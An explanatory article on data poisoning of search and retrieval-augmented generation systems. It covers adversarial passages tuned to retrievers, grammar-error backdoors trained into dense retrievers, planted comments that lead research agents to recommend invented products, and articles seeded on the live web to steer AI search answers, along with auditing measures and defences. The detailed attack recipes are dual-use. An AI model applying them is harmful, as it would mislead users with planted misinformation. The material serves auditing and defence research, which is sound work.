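# Data poisoning of search and retrieval systems through query-triggered passages: how it works and how to audit for it

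## How search systems rank passages, and how a query can act as a trigger

A search system compares a query with a stored collection of texts, called the corpus, and returns the few that score highest. These texts are usually passages of about 100 words cut from longer documents, though web search engines also rank whole pages. Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the corpus so that the system returns them when it should not. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when somebody alters the examples a ranking model learns from so that the model ranks wrongly once it is in use.

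Some planted passages appear for many queries, so an operator is likely to notice them. Others appear only when the query has a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a grammar mistake, a certain word, a topic or a language. To understand how a missing "the" can change which document ranks first, we need to start with how ranking works without poisoning.

### One query, from typed words to written answer

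*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron in the films, and the system has to find that passage among millions.

The older way is to count shared words. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word $t$ that occurs in the passage $p$:

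$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

IDF is a weight that is large for rare words, and $f(t,p)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops raising the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for length. The Baker passage scores on "lord" and "rings" but not on "bad guy", because it uses the word "villain". A passage that happens to contain "bad guy" can outrank it without answering the question. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Led to Mislead* that spammers once exploited word counting by stuffing pages with likely search terms, which simple filters often caught.

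A dense retriever replaces the count with geometry. One neural network, the query encoder $E_Q$, turns the query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another, the passage encoder $E_P$, does the same for each passage. The score is the query embedding times the passage embedding, multiplied number by number and added up:

$$\text{score}(q,p)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)=\sum_i E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

Each embedding in the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues has 768 numbers. The passage embeddings do not depend on the query, so the operator computes them once and stores them, and each search only has to embed the query. Training can put "bad guy" near "villain", and the Baker passage then scores well for a query about a "bad guy" without containing those words. On Natural Questions, a test set drawn from real Google queries, the dense retriever had a passage containing the answer in its top 20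 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%, on SQuAD, whose question writers had the passage in front of them and borrowed its words. Many systems run both methods and merge the lists, so a planted passage can reach the results through either one.

A dense retriever is fast but fairly crude because it never processes the query and the passage together. To compensate, a re-ranker rescores a short list of candidates. It is usually a cross-encoder, which takes the query and one passage as a single input and outputs a score, and this takes too much computation to run on millions of passages per search. Google also narrows its results in stages. Its ranking signals cut tens of thousands of pages to several hundred, and later stages that include machine learning order those pages, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu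 Nayak*. A planted passage must survive every stage, so testing only the retriever can overstate how much planted text reaches users. But re-ranking doesn't reliably filter out manipulated text. Bigdeli and colleagues inserted machine-written sentences into documents and lifted many of the documents into the top ten, and the method also worked on cross-encoders, embedding-based rankers and rankers built on large language models.

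The search system returns the top-k, the k highest-ranked passages. Position matters a great deal to people reading a results page. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) reported in *Data Voids* that fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page. Position matters even more when a language model writes the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model composes a reply from the query, the top-k passages and a standing instruction, so a passage ranked just below the top k has no influence on the reply.

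AI answers have also made the phrasing of a query matter more. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches in March and April 2026, and an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its results, appeared for nearly 65% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. WashU (2026) also reports that 29.8% of the web domains cited in the overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so an audit of the ranked list does not cover the summary. Google's conversational AI Mode splits one request into many related searches (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*), so the text that reaches the retriever may differ from what the user typed. This rewriting could remove a trigger or introduce one, and an auditor who tests only at the search box will not know which.

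### How training decides what counts as a match

Nobody writes down what the numbers in an embedding mean. They come out of contrastive training, which works on pairs: a query $q$ and a passage $p^+$ that answers it. For each pair the trainer also supplies negatives, passages $p^-$ that do not answer the query, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{score}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\,\text{score}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\,\text{score}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

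The fraction is the right passage's share of the total. If the right passage scores 0.9 and a single negative scores 0.1, the fraction is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Widening the gap between the two scores from 0.8 to 3 reduces the loss to about 0.05. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes other passages away.

Most negatives take no extra work to collect, because in a batch of 128 pairs each query can use the other 127 queries' passages. These are easy to reject, since a passage about tax law has little in common with a question about Sauron. Hard negatives are wrong passages that look right. Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25 to find passages that share most of the question's words but lack the answer. Such passages are likely to be on the same topic, so the model can't rely on topic alone and has to learn finer features, as *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval,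 Too* (2021) puts it. Hard negatives are still in use. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) takes them from the top 20 results of the retriever being trained, then uses a cross-encoder to remove any that score above 60% of the right passage's score. This is a sensible precaution, because an unlabelled passage may in fact hold the answer.

Encoders can reduce the training loss by using any feature that queries share with their correct passages and that the negatives lack, whether or not it relates to meaning. Topic is usually the strongest such feature, but encoders will use whatever else helps, even when no one has poisoned the data. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that dense retrievers favour short documents, matches near the beginning of a document, repeated names and literal overlap with the query. When several of these biases combined, the models chose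 the document containing the answer over a synthetic one without it less than 10% of the time.

### A toy example with two numbers

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how strongly the text concerns the right topic and one for how strongly it shows faulty grammar. The corpus holds a legitimate passage at (0.9, 0), which is on topic and correctly written, and a planted passage at (0.1, 0.9), which is mostly off topic and full of grammatical errors. A user asks the same question twice, once in correct grammar and once with a grammatical mistake.

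| Query | Score of the sound passage (0.9, 0) | Score of the planted passage (0.1, 0.9) | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (1, 0) | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1 | Sound passage |
| With a grammar error: (1, 1) | 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.0 | Planted passage |

The sound passage scores 0.9 both times. The error only gives the planted passage a second source of points, so a system that shows two results would still show the sound one next to the planted one.

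The result also depends on the strength of the error signal. On the query (1, g), the planted passage scores 0.1 + 0.9g, so it beats the sound passage's 0.9 once g exceeds about 0.89. A weaker signal leaves the ranking unchanged, which is one reason why real triggers work on some queries and fail on others. Some systems first scale every embedding to length 1 (cosine similarity), but the planted passage still wins at g = 1, by 0.78 to 0.71. With the plain product, an attacker can also raise a passage's score by making its embedding longer. If the planted passage's embedding is doubled to (0.2, 1.8), it wins once g exceeds about 0.39 and still loses to the sound passage on the clean query, 0.2 to 0.9. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, that retrieval by plain product is more vulnerable to poisoning than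 retrieval by cosine.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and no labelled axis for grammar. The example also assumes that a grammatical error changes the query's embedding. If the retriever ignored grammar, it would place both versions of the query at (1, 0), and the planted passage would never rank first. A trigger therefore works only if the retriever already responds to the triggering feature or the attacker can make it respond.

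### What an attacker may control

That condition makes access the natural way to sort attacks.

| What the attacker controls | What this permits | Triggers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A public page that the system indexes | Writing any text on that page. The attacker cannot delete other documents or change the ranking model. | Words, phrases, topics, spellings or languages that the existing retriever already tells apart |
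| A comment or edit on someone else's page | Adding a few words to a page that already ranks well | The topic of the host page: any question for which the system already returns it |
| Part of the training data | Altering some of the query–passage pairs. The attacker still has to get a passage into the corpus. | Features to which a normal retriever gives little weight, such as grammar errors, if they recur in the altered pairs |
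| The retriever itself | Training or replacing the model before the operator installs it | Almost any feature that training can instil, including a rare word of the attacker's choosing |

Control of a public page is the weakest form of access and the most widely available. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, took questions from two public test collections and added five documents for each, all repeating the question in full, so that the question's own wording was the trigger. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, those five made up 0.10% of the corpus. At least one reached the top ten for every question with BM25, with an older semantic method, with the two merged, and with BGE-small, a pretrained dense retriever.

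A comment added to an existing page benefits from the rank that page already has. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many web searches and write a report. The agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries across related questions. An attacker who adds a sentence to such a page doesn't need to know how users will phrase the question or how the agent will search. However, the attack is less precise, because it reaches whatever queries already lead to the page.

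The lower half of the table covers backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the trigger is present. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, also includes "test-time" backdoors, where the attacker leaves the model unchanged and tailors planted text to a trigger. An auditor should distinguish between the two, because cleaning the corpus fixes a test-time backdoor but leaves a trained-in one that another planted passage could exploit.

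Zhang, Xin and colleagues consider attacker access to the model often unrealistic, particularly where the operator uses a closed or publicly trusted retriever. Tran and colleagues point out that attackers can obtain and modify open models of the sort that developers download from sites such as Hugging Face. How realistic access is therefore depends on where a given system's retriever came from and who chose the examples for any later training. An auditor can usually establish those facts in an afternoon and use them to determine which rows of the table apply.

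### What to measure, and why clean queries miss the trigger

Three measures recur in this literature. Each is a share of test queries, for a fixed k:

- Retrieval accuracy: the top-k contains a right passage.
- Attack success rate: the top-k contains at least one planted passage.
- Safe retrieval accuracy: the top-k contains a right passage and no planted one.

Retrieval accuracy, safe retrieval accuracy and attack success rate together give the share of queries with each of four outcomes. Safe retrieval accuracy is the share that return correct passages and no planted ones. Subtracting it from retrieval accuracy gives the share that return both correct and planted passages. Subtracting that share from the attack success rate gives the share that return only planted passages. The remaining queries return neither.

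In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to respond to grammar errors and placed 10,000 faulty passages in a corpus of 21 million. The table gives the four outcomes for the top five results on Natural Questions, calculated from their three measures.

| Outcome in the top 5 | Untampered retriever, clean queries | Backdoored retriever, clean queries | Backdoored retriever, queries with errors |
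|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 68.14% | 67.06% | 42.60% |
| Right and planted | 0.36% | 0.31% | 5.29% |
| Planted only | 0.17% | 0.22% | 13.63% |
| Neither | 31.33% | 32.41% | 38.48% |

On clean queries, the attack success rate is 0.53% for both retrievers. The backdoored retriever loses about one point of retrieval accuracy, which a development team could easily attribute to chance variation between training runs. When queries contain errors, its attack success rate is 18.92%. Running more clean queries would not reveal the backdoor, because in the toy example they are all at (1, 0), where other passages outrank the planted one.

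Including a few queries with errors in the test set hardly helps the auditor either. If 1% of queries contain an error, the overall attack success rate rises from 0.53% to about 0.71%, or from roughly five hits per thousand queries to seven. The attack becomes noticeable only when the auditor scores the queries with errors separately.

Published figures need care because papers use the same name for different counts. Zhang, Xin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the language model gives the attacker's answer, which happens after retrieval. Sung and colleagues separate exposure to a passage aimed at the current query from exposure to any planted passage. In one test with many planted passages, these rates were 80.5% and 96.6%, respectively. Their safe retrieval measure is also strict. With BM25 and the semantic method merged, it fell to zero on SciFact because every result list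 contained a planted passage, although 54.7% of the attacked queries still returned a correct passage. The zero doesn't show how many answers would have been wrong.

A planted passage can also rank first without a trigger if the corpus has few competing passages. Golebiewski and boyd define a data void as a search term for which the available relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Poor sources can rank high for such terms because they have so little competition, but it is disputed how much data voids explain what people see in news search. In the toy example, deleting the sound passage moves the planted one to first place for the clean query, with a score of 0.1.

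## Passages written to match a chosen group of queries

Without changing the retriever, an outsider can add a passage that scores higher than the others for questions on a chosen topic or in a chosen wording. That topic or wording is the trigger. Because the attack doesn't change the model, there is no backdoor in it for an auditor to find.

Ordinary test queries can reveal these planted passages, because a correctly spelled question from the chosen group triggers them. A test set with no questions from that group will miss them.

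### One passage for many questions

Earlier attacks on retrieval edited a passage to raise its rank for one query or a handful. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to work on questions the attacker has never seen. It starts from an ordinary passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps tokens one at a time, keeping a swap if it raises the passage's average score over a batch of training questions. At each step, the attack narrows the choice of swaps by using the retriever's gradients to estimate how much each one would change the score. The attacker therefore needs a full copy of the retriever to compute the gradients, as well as a sample of real questions.

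For a planted passage $a$ and a group of queries $G$, the quantity to raise is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q \in G} E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(a)=\bar{e}_G\cdot E_P(a)$$

where $\bar{e}_G$ is the average of the group's query embeddings. The two sides are equal because the score is a plain product: averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring the passage once against the average query. The attack therefore aims a passage at the middle of a group of questions, and it works best when those questions lie close together.

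Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for basketball and one for plant biology. Basketball questions are at (1, 0), plant questions are at (0, 1), and each group has a legitimate passage that scores 0.9. A planted passage whose embedding has length 1 and points halfway between the groups, at about (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71 for both and ranks below the legitimate passage each time. Two planted passages at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 1.0 for their own group and 0 for the other. Zhong and colleagues therefore sorted the training questions into clusters by embedding and made one passage per cluster.

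An attacker who can increase the norm of a passage's embedding doesn't need to cluster the queries. A single passage at (1.5, 1.5) scores 1.5 for both groups of queries and outranks both sound passages.

How well this works varies between real retrievers. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the 2023 code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (HotFlip is the token-swapping technique). The table gives the share of Natural Questions test queries with at least one planted passage in the top 20 results, from a corpus of 2.7 million passages.

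| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labelled pairs | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, trained further on web search questions | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE, trained on labelled pairs | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

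Li and colleagues suspect that the original 0.5% was a typing error. The other rerun results are close to the 2023 figures or somewhat below them.

The attack in the first row is hardly a triggered one, because a single nonsense string came up for more than 80% of all questions. An operator would notice it on the first day. Long embeddings are the likely cause. On a small corpus of debating arguments, Li and colleagues found that passages planted against Contriever had embeddings of length 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, a retriever that resisted the attack much better, the lengths were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for normal ones. When Zhong and colleagues capped Contriever's passage embeddings at a length of 1.75, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and retrieval accuracy fell by about three points.

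In the last two rows, the attacker has to target the questions one group at a time, and 50 passages leave most questions unaffected. With 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the corpus, the attack affected at least half of the test queries on every single-vector retriever that Zhong and colleagues tried.

The best-known figure from the 2023 paper is that 50 passages misled the retriever on over 94% of questions in domains the attacker had not trained on. That figure comes from Contriever, the weakest retriever in the table. Zhong and colleagues tuned the passages on Natural Questions and inserted them into other corpora, where they reached the top 20 for 94.1% of finance questions, 97.2% of questions from the Quora forum, 76.1% of queries on a scientific corpus and 69.6% on a debating corpus. When they inserted only the passage whose cluster best fitted each query, the finance rate dropped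 to 74.0% and the scientific rate to 28.6%. Much of the reach into new domains therefore came from passages aimed at other questions, as one would expect if passages ranked highly because their embedding vectors were long.

BM25 returned none of the planted passages, and passages tuned to one retriever almost never worked on another. The success rate stayed below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and Li and colleagues found success rates that were mostly zero when they tested seven retrievers against each other. An attacker therefore needs the same model the operator runs. Attackers can download it if the operator uses a public model unchanged, but apparently not if the operator has trained it further on private data.

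Li and colleagues used passages from the corpus instead of training queries, and aimed at the middle of each cluster of passages. An outsider can collect such passages by searching. Planted text amounting to 0.01% of the corpus gave a top-20 success rate above 80% on both versions of Contriever. The two corpora were small, so 0.01% means about one passage in one and six in the other. The same attack had little effect on Dragon+ or on the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues. Li and colleagues also cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware by scoring against the average query, the right-hand side of the equation above.

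### From word salad to ordinary prose

Anyone who reads one of these passages can see that something is wrong. The one that Zhong and colleagues tuned to a cluster of basketball questions names a team and a player among dozens of unrelated words. They also showed that such passages can carry a readable message. When they fixed a conspiracy-theory sentence at the start and tuned only the text after it, ten passages reached 59.6% of questions, though the tuned text was still gibberish. A standard filter for odd text separated the 2023 passages from Wikipedia almost perfectly.

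*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose text is harder to filter. The attacker knows no queries and starts with a passage that already ranks well. A small network then searches for different words that keep the passage's embedding nearly the same. Odd text is usually measured by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. On Natural Questions, the new passages had an average perplexity of 231, compared with about 8,000 for HotFlip's, but they entered the top ten for only 49% of sampled queries, compared with 77% for HotFlip's.

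Three retrieval experts read a sample of 30 of the new passages and judged that about 90% did not answer the question. The text is still nonsense to a person, though it may get past a filter. The paper's headline success rates call for caution, because Li, Lupart and colleagues count a success whenever the planted passage outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. On one test set, a baseline that only added random noise succeeded 73.5% of the time by that measure but reached the top ten for 2.3% of queries.

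More recent attackers can skip the tuning and have a language model write a normal paragraph on the topic, which doesn't require a copy of the retriever. To be retrieved, the passage must be relevant or sit on a page that already ranks well. An auditor who reads it sees a plausible claim in good English. The planted text in the two 2026 studies of AI search described below was of this kind.

### Several attackers after one question

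Most published success rates come from tests with one attacker per question. Questions worth attacking, such as those about elections or rival products, are likely to draw more than one. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven published methods alone and then against each other. In each contested round, two to seven attackers promoted different wrong answers to the same question, and the researchers rotated the answers so that no method always had the easy one. An attacker succeeded when the language model gave its answer.

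| Method | Success alone | Success against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, attacker can inspect the retriever | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, attacker cannot | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| The method of Zhong and colleagues | 41% | 6% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% |

Part of the fall occurs because an answer that endorses one claim usually rules out the others. If seven equally good attackers fooled the model every time, each would win about one round in seven, but the user would get a wrong answer in every round. The right-hand column therefore shows how often a single attacker succeeds, not how often users get wrong answers.

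The ranking of the methods also changes when attacks compete. AdvDecoding does much worse than the second version of PoisonedRAG when each is used alone, but slightly better when they compete. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the part of the planted text that gets it retrieved, rather than the part that misleads the model. AdvDecoding's false claim is weaker, but its text is better at getting retrieved, and GASLITE leads on both counts.

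The attackers' access to the retriever ranged from full to none, but they all targeted questions whose wording they knew. Chen and colleagues relaxed that assumption by using a language model to reword each question ten times, letting the attackers tune on five versions and testing on the other five. GASLITE still succeeded 81% of the time when it was the only attack and 50% when it competed with others, so an attacker who knew what people wanted to find out could succeed without knowing the exact wording of their questions.

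An auditor checking a query that several attackers have targeted would find passages that fit the question closely but contradict one another. Removing one attacker's passages can help another attacker, so it is worth rerunning the query after each removal. ContentPoison succeeded 36% of the time alone but only 10% alongside passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method, so removing only those passages could restore most of its success. Defences designed for single attackers also had mixed results. TrustRAG, the best of the three that Chen and colleagues tried, cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's second version from 74% to 5% when it attacked alone, but GASLITE's only from 87% to 80%.

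### One sentence on a page that agents already read

Experiments like these add documents to a fixed corpus. On the open web, an attacker cannot be sure a new page will rank, so the Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues adds text to pages that research agents already retrieve. It covers 176 questions in 11 topics, including cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. Pages written by users, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what three open-source agents retrieved.

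For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. They ran software between the agent and the search engine that appended about 13 words to the short extract from that page in the search results. The added words promoted something that does not exist. The software added them only if the search engine had returned the page without the researchers' intervention, and the researchers posted nothing online.

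| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports naming the invented item, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The widely quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column and applies only to runs that retrieved the page. Over all runs, the range is 22% to 37%. Reports named the item only when the agent had retrieved the altered page.

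Even the results in the last column come from a simulation. On a real site, the comment would have to get past the moderators, enter the search index and appear in the extract that the search engine shows. Zhang and colleagues tested none of these steps. They also chose the pages from the agents' own search logs, which an outsider would have to approximate by running searches. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now more than two years old. One choice made the attack harder: they put the text at the end of the content, the least favourable spot for an attacker. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread still named the item.

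Results varied widely by subject. An invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in at least two thirds of the reports that STORM and Co-STORM wrote after retrieving the page, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in none of STORM's and 30% of Co-STORM's. On dietary supplements, the agents rarely returned to the same user-written page, so the first experiment had almost no pages to target. Moderators of a supplements forum later said that people were already trying this there, and Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions adapted from such forums through Co-STORM. It retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

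This attacker has to know the topic, a sample of the questions people ask about it and the pages repeatedly retrieved for them, but not the retriever or the language model. An auditor who reads the agent's finished report sees an unfamiliar name with a citation to a genuine, long-standing discussion. The agent's logs are more useful because they show which editable pages recur across differently worded questions. Nearly every topic had at least one such page, and for one set of product comparisons OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions. An auditor can then read those few pages line by line, including their recent edits and comments.

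Zhang and colleagues then tried three defences.

Zhang and colleagues first blocked eight large sites with user-written content, which removes the attack on those sites along with everything useful on them. They conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, but the loss they measured on Co-STORM was slight, with an automatic quality score falling from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible but untested.

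Three detectors that screened incoming text by how predictable it was did only slightly better than chance. The planted sentences were more fluent than what real users had written, so a filter that discards odd text would have removed the users' writing instead. Asking a language model to judge each extract would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it covered only user-written pages, and 33% to 61% if it covered everything. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not test how many planted sentences such a judge would catch.

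The third defence compares the finished report with a clean one. Reports containing the invented item were closer to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions within the topic were to each other. This is limited evidence against the defence, because two reports on the same question should be alike anyway. A second clean run on the same question would have made a stricter comparison, but the defence would probably still have failed, because one added sentence changes very little of a long report.

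Zhang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's and Google's research agents without posting false text on the live web, so they only counted the agents' citations. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and three citations in total in OpenAI's product.

### An invented concept on the live web

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published articles on the live web in April 2026 about a concept they had made up. They first checked that ten AI search tools had nothing on it. Each article contained distinctive names, phrases or figures, so the team could trace any later appearance in an answer to that article. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited an article, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity. Among answers from each tool's first citation onwards, 63% cited an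 article and 32% repeated one of its distinctive details.

Two other topics in the same experiment did much worse. Three tools cited articles that took a side on an already widely discussed opinion question, and 3.5% of later answers repeated a distinctive detail from the articles. Three tools also cited articles about an invented product, and its details appeared in 4.7% of the answers.

The first concept worked, and so did nine of the ten other invented topics that Liu and colleagues tested, which included foods, places and products. Each of the nine got a citation or left a trace in an answer within a week. The test for success was lenient, as one hit in 210 answers was enough, but the typical topic reached about half of the tools.

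The experimenters created their own data void by making up a term. The weak result for the opinion question fits the idea that existing coverage protects a topic. The result for the invented product fits less well, because that product had no competing coverage either. Liu and colleagues note that the topics differed in several ways at once and do not settle on a single cause. They also do not claim that this method can reliably change an arbitrary answer. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a member of the public can supply the answers AI search tools give about a term nobody else has written about.

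The attacker needed to know which sites each tool tends to cite, but did not need access to any retriever. Liu and colleagues learned this by asking all ten tools a fixed set of questions and collecting 17,211 citations. On average, eight of the ten sites each tool cited most let ordinary users publish. The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. In five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site always surfaced first, and the best result on a rarely cited site required 20 articles.

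To an auditor outside the publishing site, a citation to a tidy article on a well-known domain does not look suspicious, but the pattern across posts is more revealing. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research method. Within half an hour, the firm put 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had earlier posted about unrelated lines of business. One tool, Doubao, cited one of the posts within the next hour. Liu and colleagues also list near-identical text across sites, posts minutes apart and citations to pages only hours old as signs of a paid campaign. They have not measured how often these signs would catch a paid campaign or flag an innocent one, and they warn against using them to label a single page as paid.

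Liu and colleagues deleted every article from the first experiment after eleven days and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations declined, but Doubao cited the deleted articles on the invented concept until the test ended. An auditor who follows such a citation will find a missing page and need a copy saved before the deletion to know what text the tool had retrieved.

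## Retrievers trained to respond to errors and ordinary words in a query

An attacker who can influence a retriever's training can teach it a new distinction, such as between questions with and without a grammar mistake, while an attacker who can only add text has to rely on distinctions the retriever already makes. The fullest published account is the grammar-error experiment whose Natural Questions figures appear in the first section. It was first described in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) and has since appeared under other titles, including *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* at a conference in 2025. Auditors should count these papers as one experiment.

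In most backdoor research, only the attacker knows the trigger. Long and colleagues wanted ordinary users to activate the backdoor by accident, so they needed a trigger that users would type but ordinary tests would miss. Grammar mistakes are common in user queries, and tests miss them if the testers write only grammatically correct questions.

### Why errors come to attract errors

The attacker starts with pairs of questions and answering passages that someone else will use to train a retriever, and inserts grammar errors into both the question and the passage in some of the pairs. In one example, the question becomes "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" and the passage opens "Logan's Run is an 1976 American science fiction action films". Researchers call this attack clean-label because every question keeps its correct passage. A reviewer who reads an altered pair sees bad English but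 a correct match, whereas matching questions to wrong passages would risk discovery at the first spot check.

Once the operator has trained the retriever, the attacker needs the corpus to contain passages with the same kinds of errors. These passages can be about anything.

The errors give each altered question something besides topic in common with its own passage, and contrastive training rewards the retriever for using it. The toy embedding of topic and grammar from the first section shows how much the retriever can gain. Suppose the encoders give errors a strength g. An altered question is then at (1, g) and its passage at (0.9, g), so the pair scores 0.9 + g². The loss against a single negative depends on what that negative contains:

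| Negative passage | Loss if the encoders ignore errors (g = 0) | Loss if they register errors (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, correct grammar: (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Different topic, correct grammar: (0, 0) | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Different topic, with errors: (0, g) | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A retriever that registers errors has a lower loss against any correctly written negative passage. The reduction is largest when the negative is on the same topic as the right passage, because topic then does little to separate them. If the negative also contains errors, it receives the same g² term as the right passage, so the reduction disappears.

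The rest of the training data consists of clean pairs, which still train the retriever to match topics. A clean question is at (1, 0), so errors in a passage add nothing to the passage's score. The retriever can therefore learn to match errors without getting noticeably worse at matching topics.

### Results on five sets of questions

Long and colleagues built a retriever to the design of Karpukhin and colleagues and had it search 21,015,324 passages from English Wikipedia. They took realistic mistakes from a collection of essays by students in Singapore, in which annotators had marked 27 types of error. They compiled about 1,000 substitutions, such as replacing "the" with "a", "an" or nothing, and applied them to 20% of the training pairs in proportion to how often the students had made them. They also put errors into 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, 0.048% of the corpus, which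 stood in for an attacker's misinformation.

The table shows how the backdoored retriever did in its top five results.

| Question set | Attack success, clean queries | Attack success, queries with errors | Retrieval accuracy, clean queries | Retrieval accuracy, queries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 18.92% | 67.37% | 47.89% |
| WebQuestions | 0.30% | 12.50% | 59.74% | 47.64% |
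| CuratedTREC | 0.43% | 8.79% | 68.88% | 56.77% |
| TriviaQA | 0.79% | 41.89% | 71.09% | 57.61% |
| SQuAD | 1.46% | 52.22% | 34.06% | 22.98% |

On SQuAD, questions with errors were more than twice as likely to retrieve a planted passage as the correct one. Longer result lists increase the exposure. In the top 50 results, the attack success rate for queries with errors was 46.04% on Natural Questions and 74.02% on SQuAD, which matters when a language model reads that many passages.

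The success rates, which range from 9% to 52%, rise with the number of training questions in each set: about 1,100 for CuratedTREC, 2,400 for WebQuestions, 58,900 for Natural Questions, 60,400 for TriviaQA and 70,100 for SQuAD. Perhaps the retriever learns the link more firmly from a larger number of altered pairs. But five sets are too few to confirm this, and Natural Questions and TriviaQA have very different success rates despite being almost the same size. Question length may also explain the differences, since a longer question has room for more errors.

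In an example from a later version of the paper, the query "What college did John Nash go to?" returned a passage about the mathematician and Princeton. With grammatical errors, as "What college do John Nash went to?", it returned one about a student called Adam, who took part in high-school debates and had an internship at NASA. That passage is still about education, as one would expect if errors add to the topic score instead of replacing it. But a faulty question about the singer Jessica Simpson's marriage returned an unrelated remark from a DVD commentary.

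The planted text doesn't need to resemble the rest of the corpus. In a smaller test on WebQuestions, with 100 planted passages among 210,000, Long and colleagues replaced the faulty Wikipedia passages with faulty film reviews. The attack success rate in the top five rose from 6.59% to 9.10%. An attacker could presumably plant advertisements or propaganda in the same way.

An attacker who plants 10,000 passages can't choose which one a given user sees. To spread a single message, the attacker would have to write it into many faulty passages, and near-identical passages are easier to spot than unrelated ones.

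### The effect of hard negatives

The attacker doesn't know which negatives the operator chose for training, so Long and colleagues trained retrievers on WebQuestions with several mixtures of in-batch negatives and hard negatives that BM25 had picked from the clean corpus.

| Negatives for each question | Clean queries, top 5 | Queries with errors, top 5 | Clean queries, top 50 | Queries with errors, top 50 |
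|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 0.10% | 3.45% | 1.67% | 14.71% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 hard | 0.30% | 12.50% | 3.74% | 35.29% |
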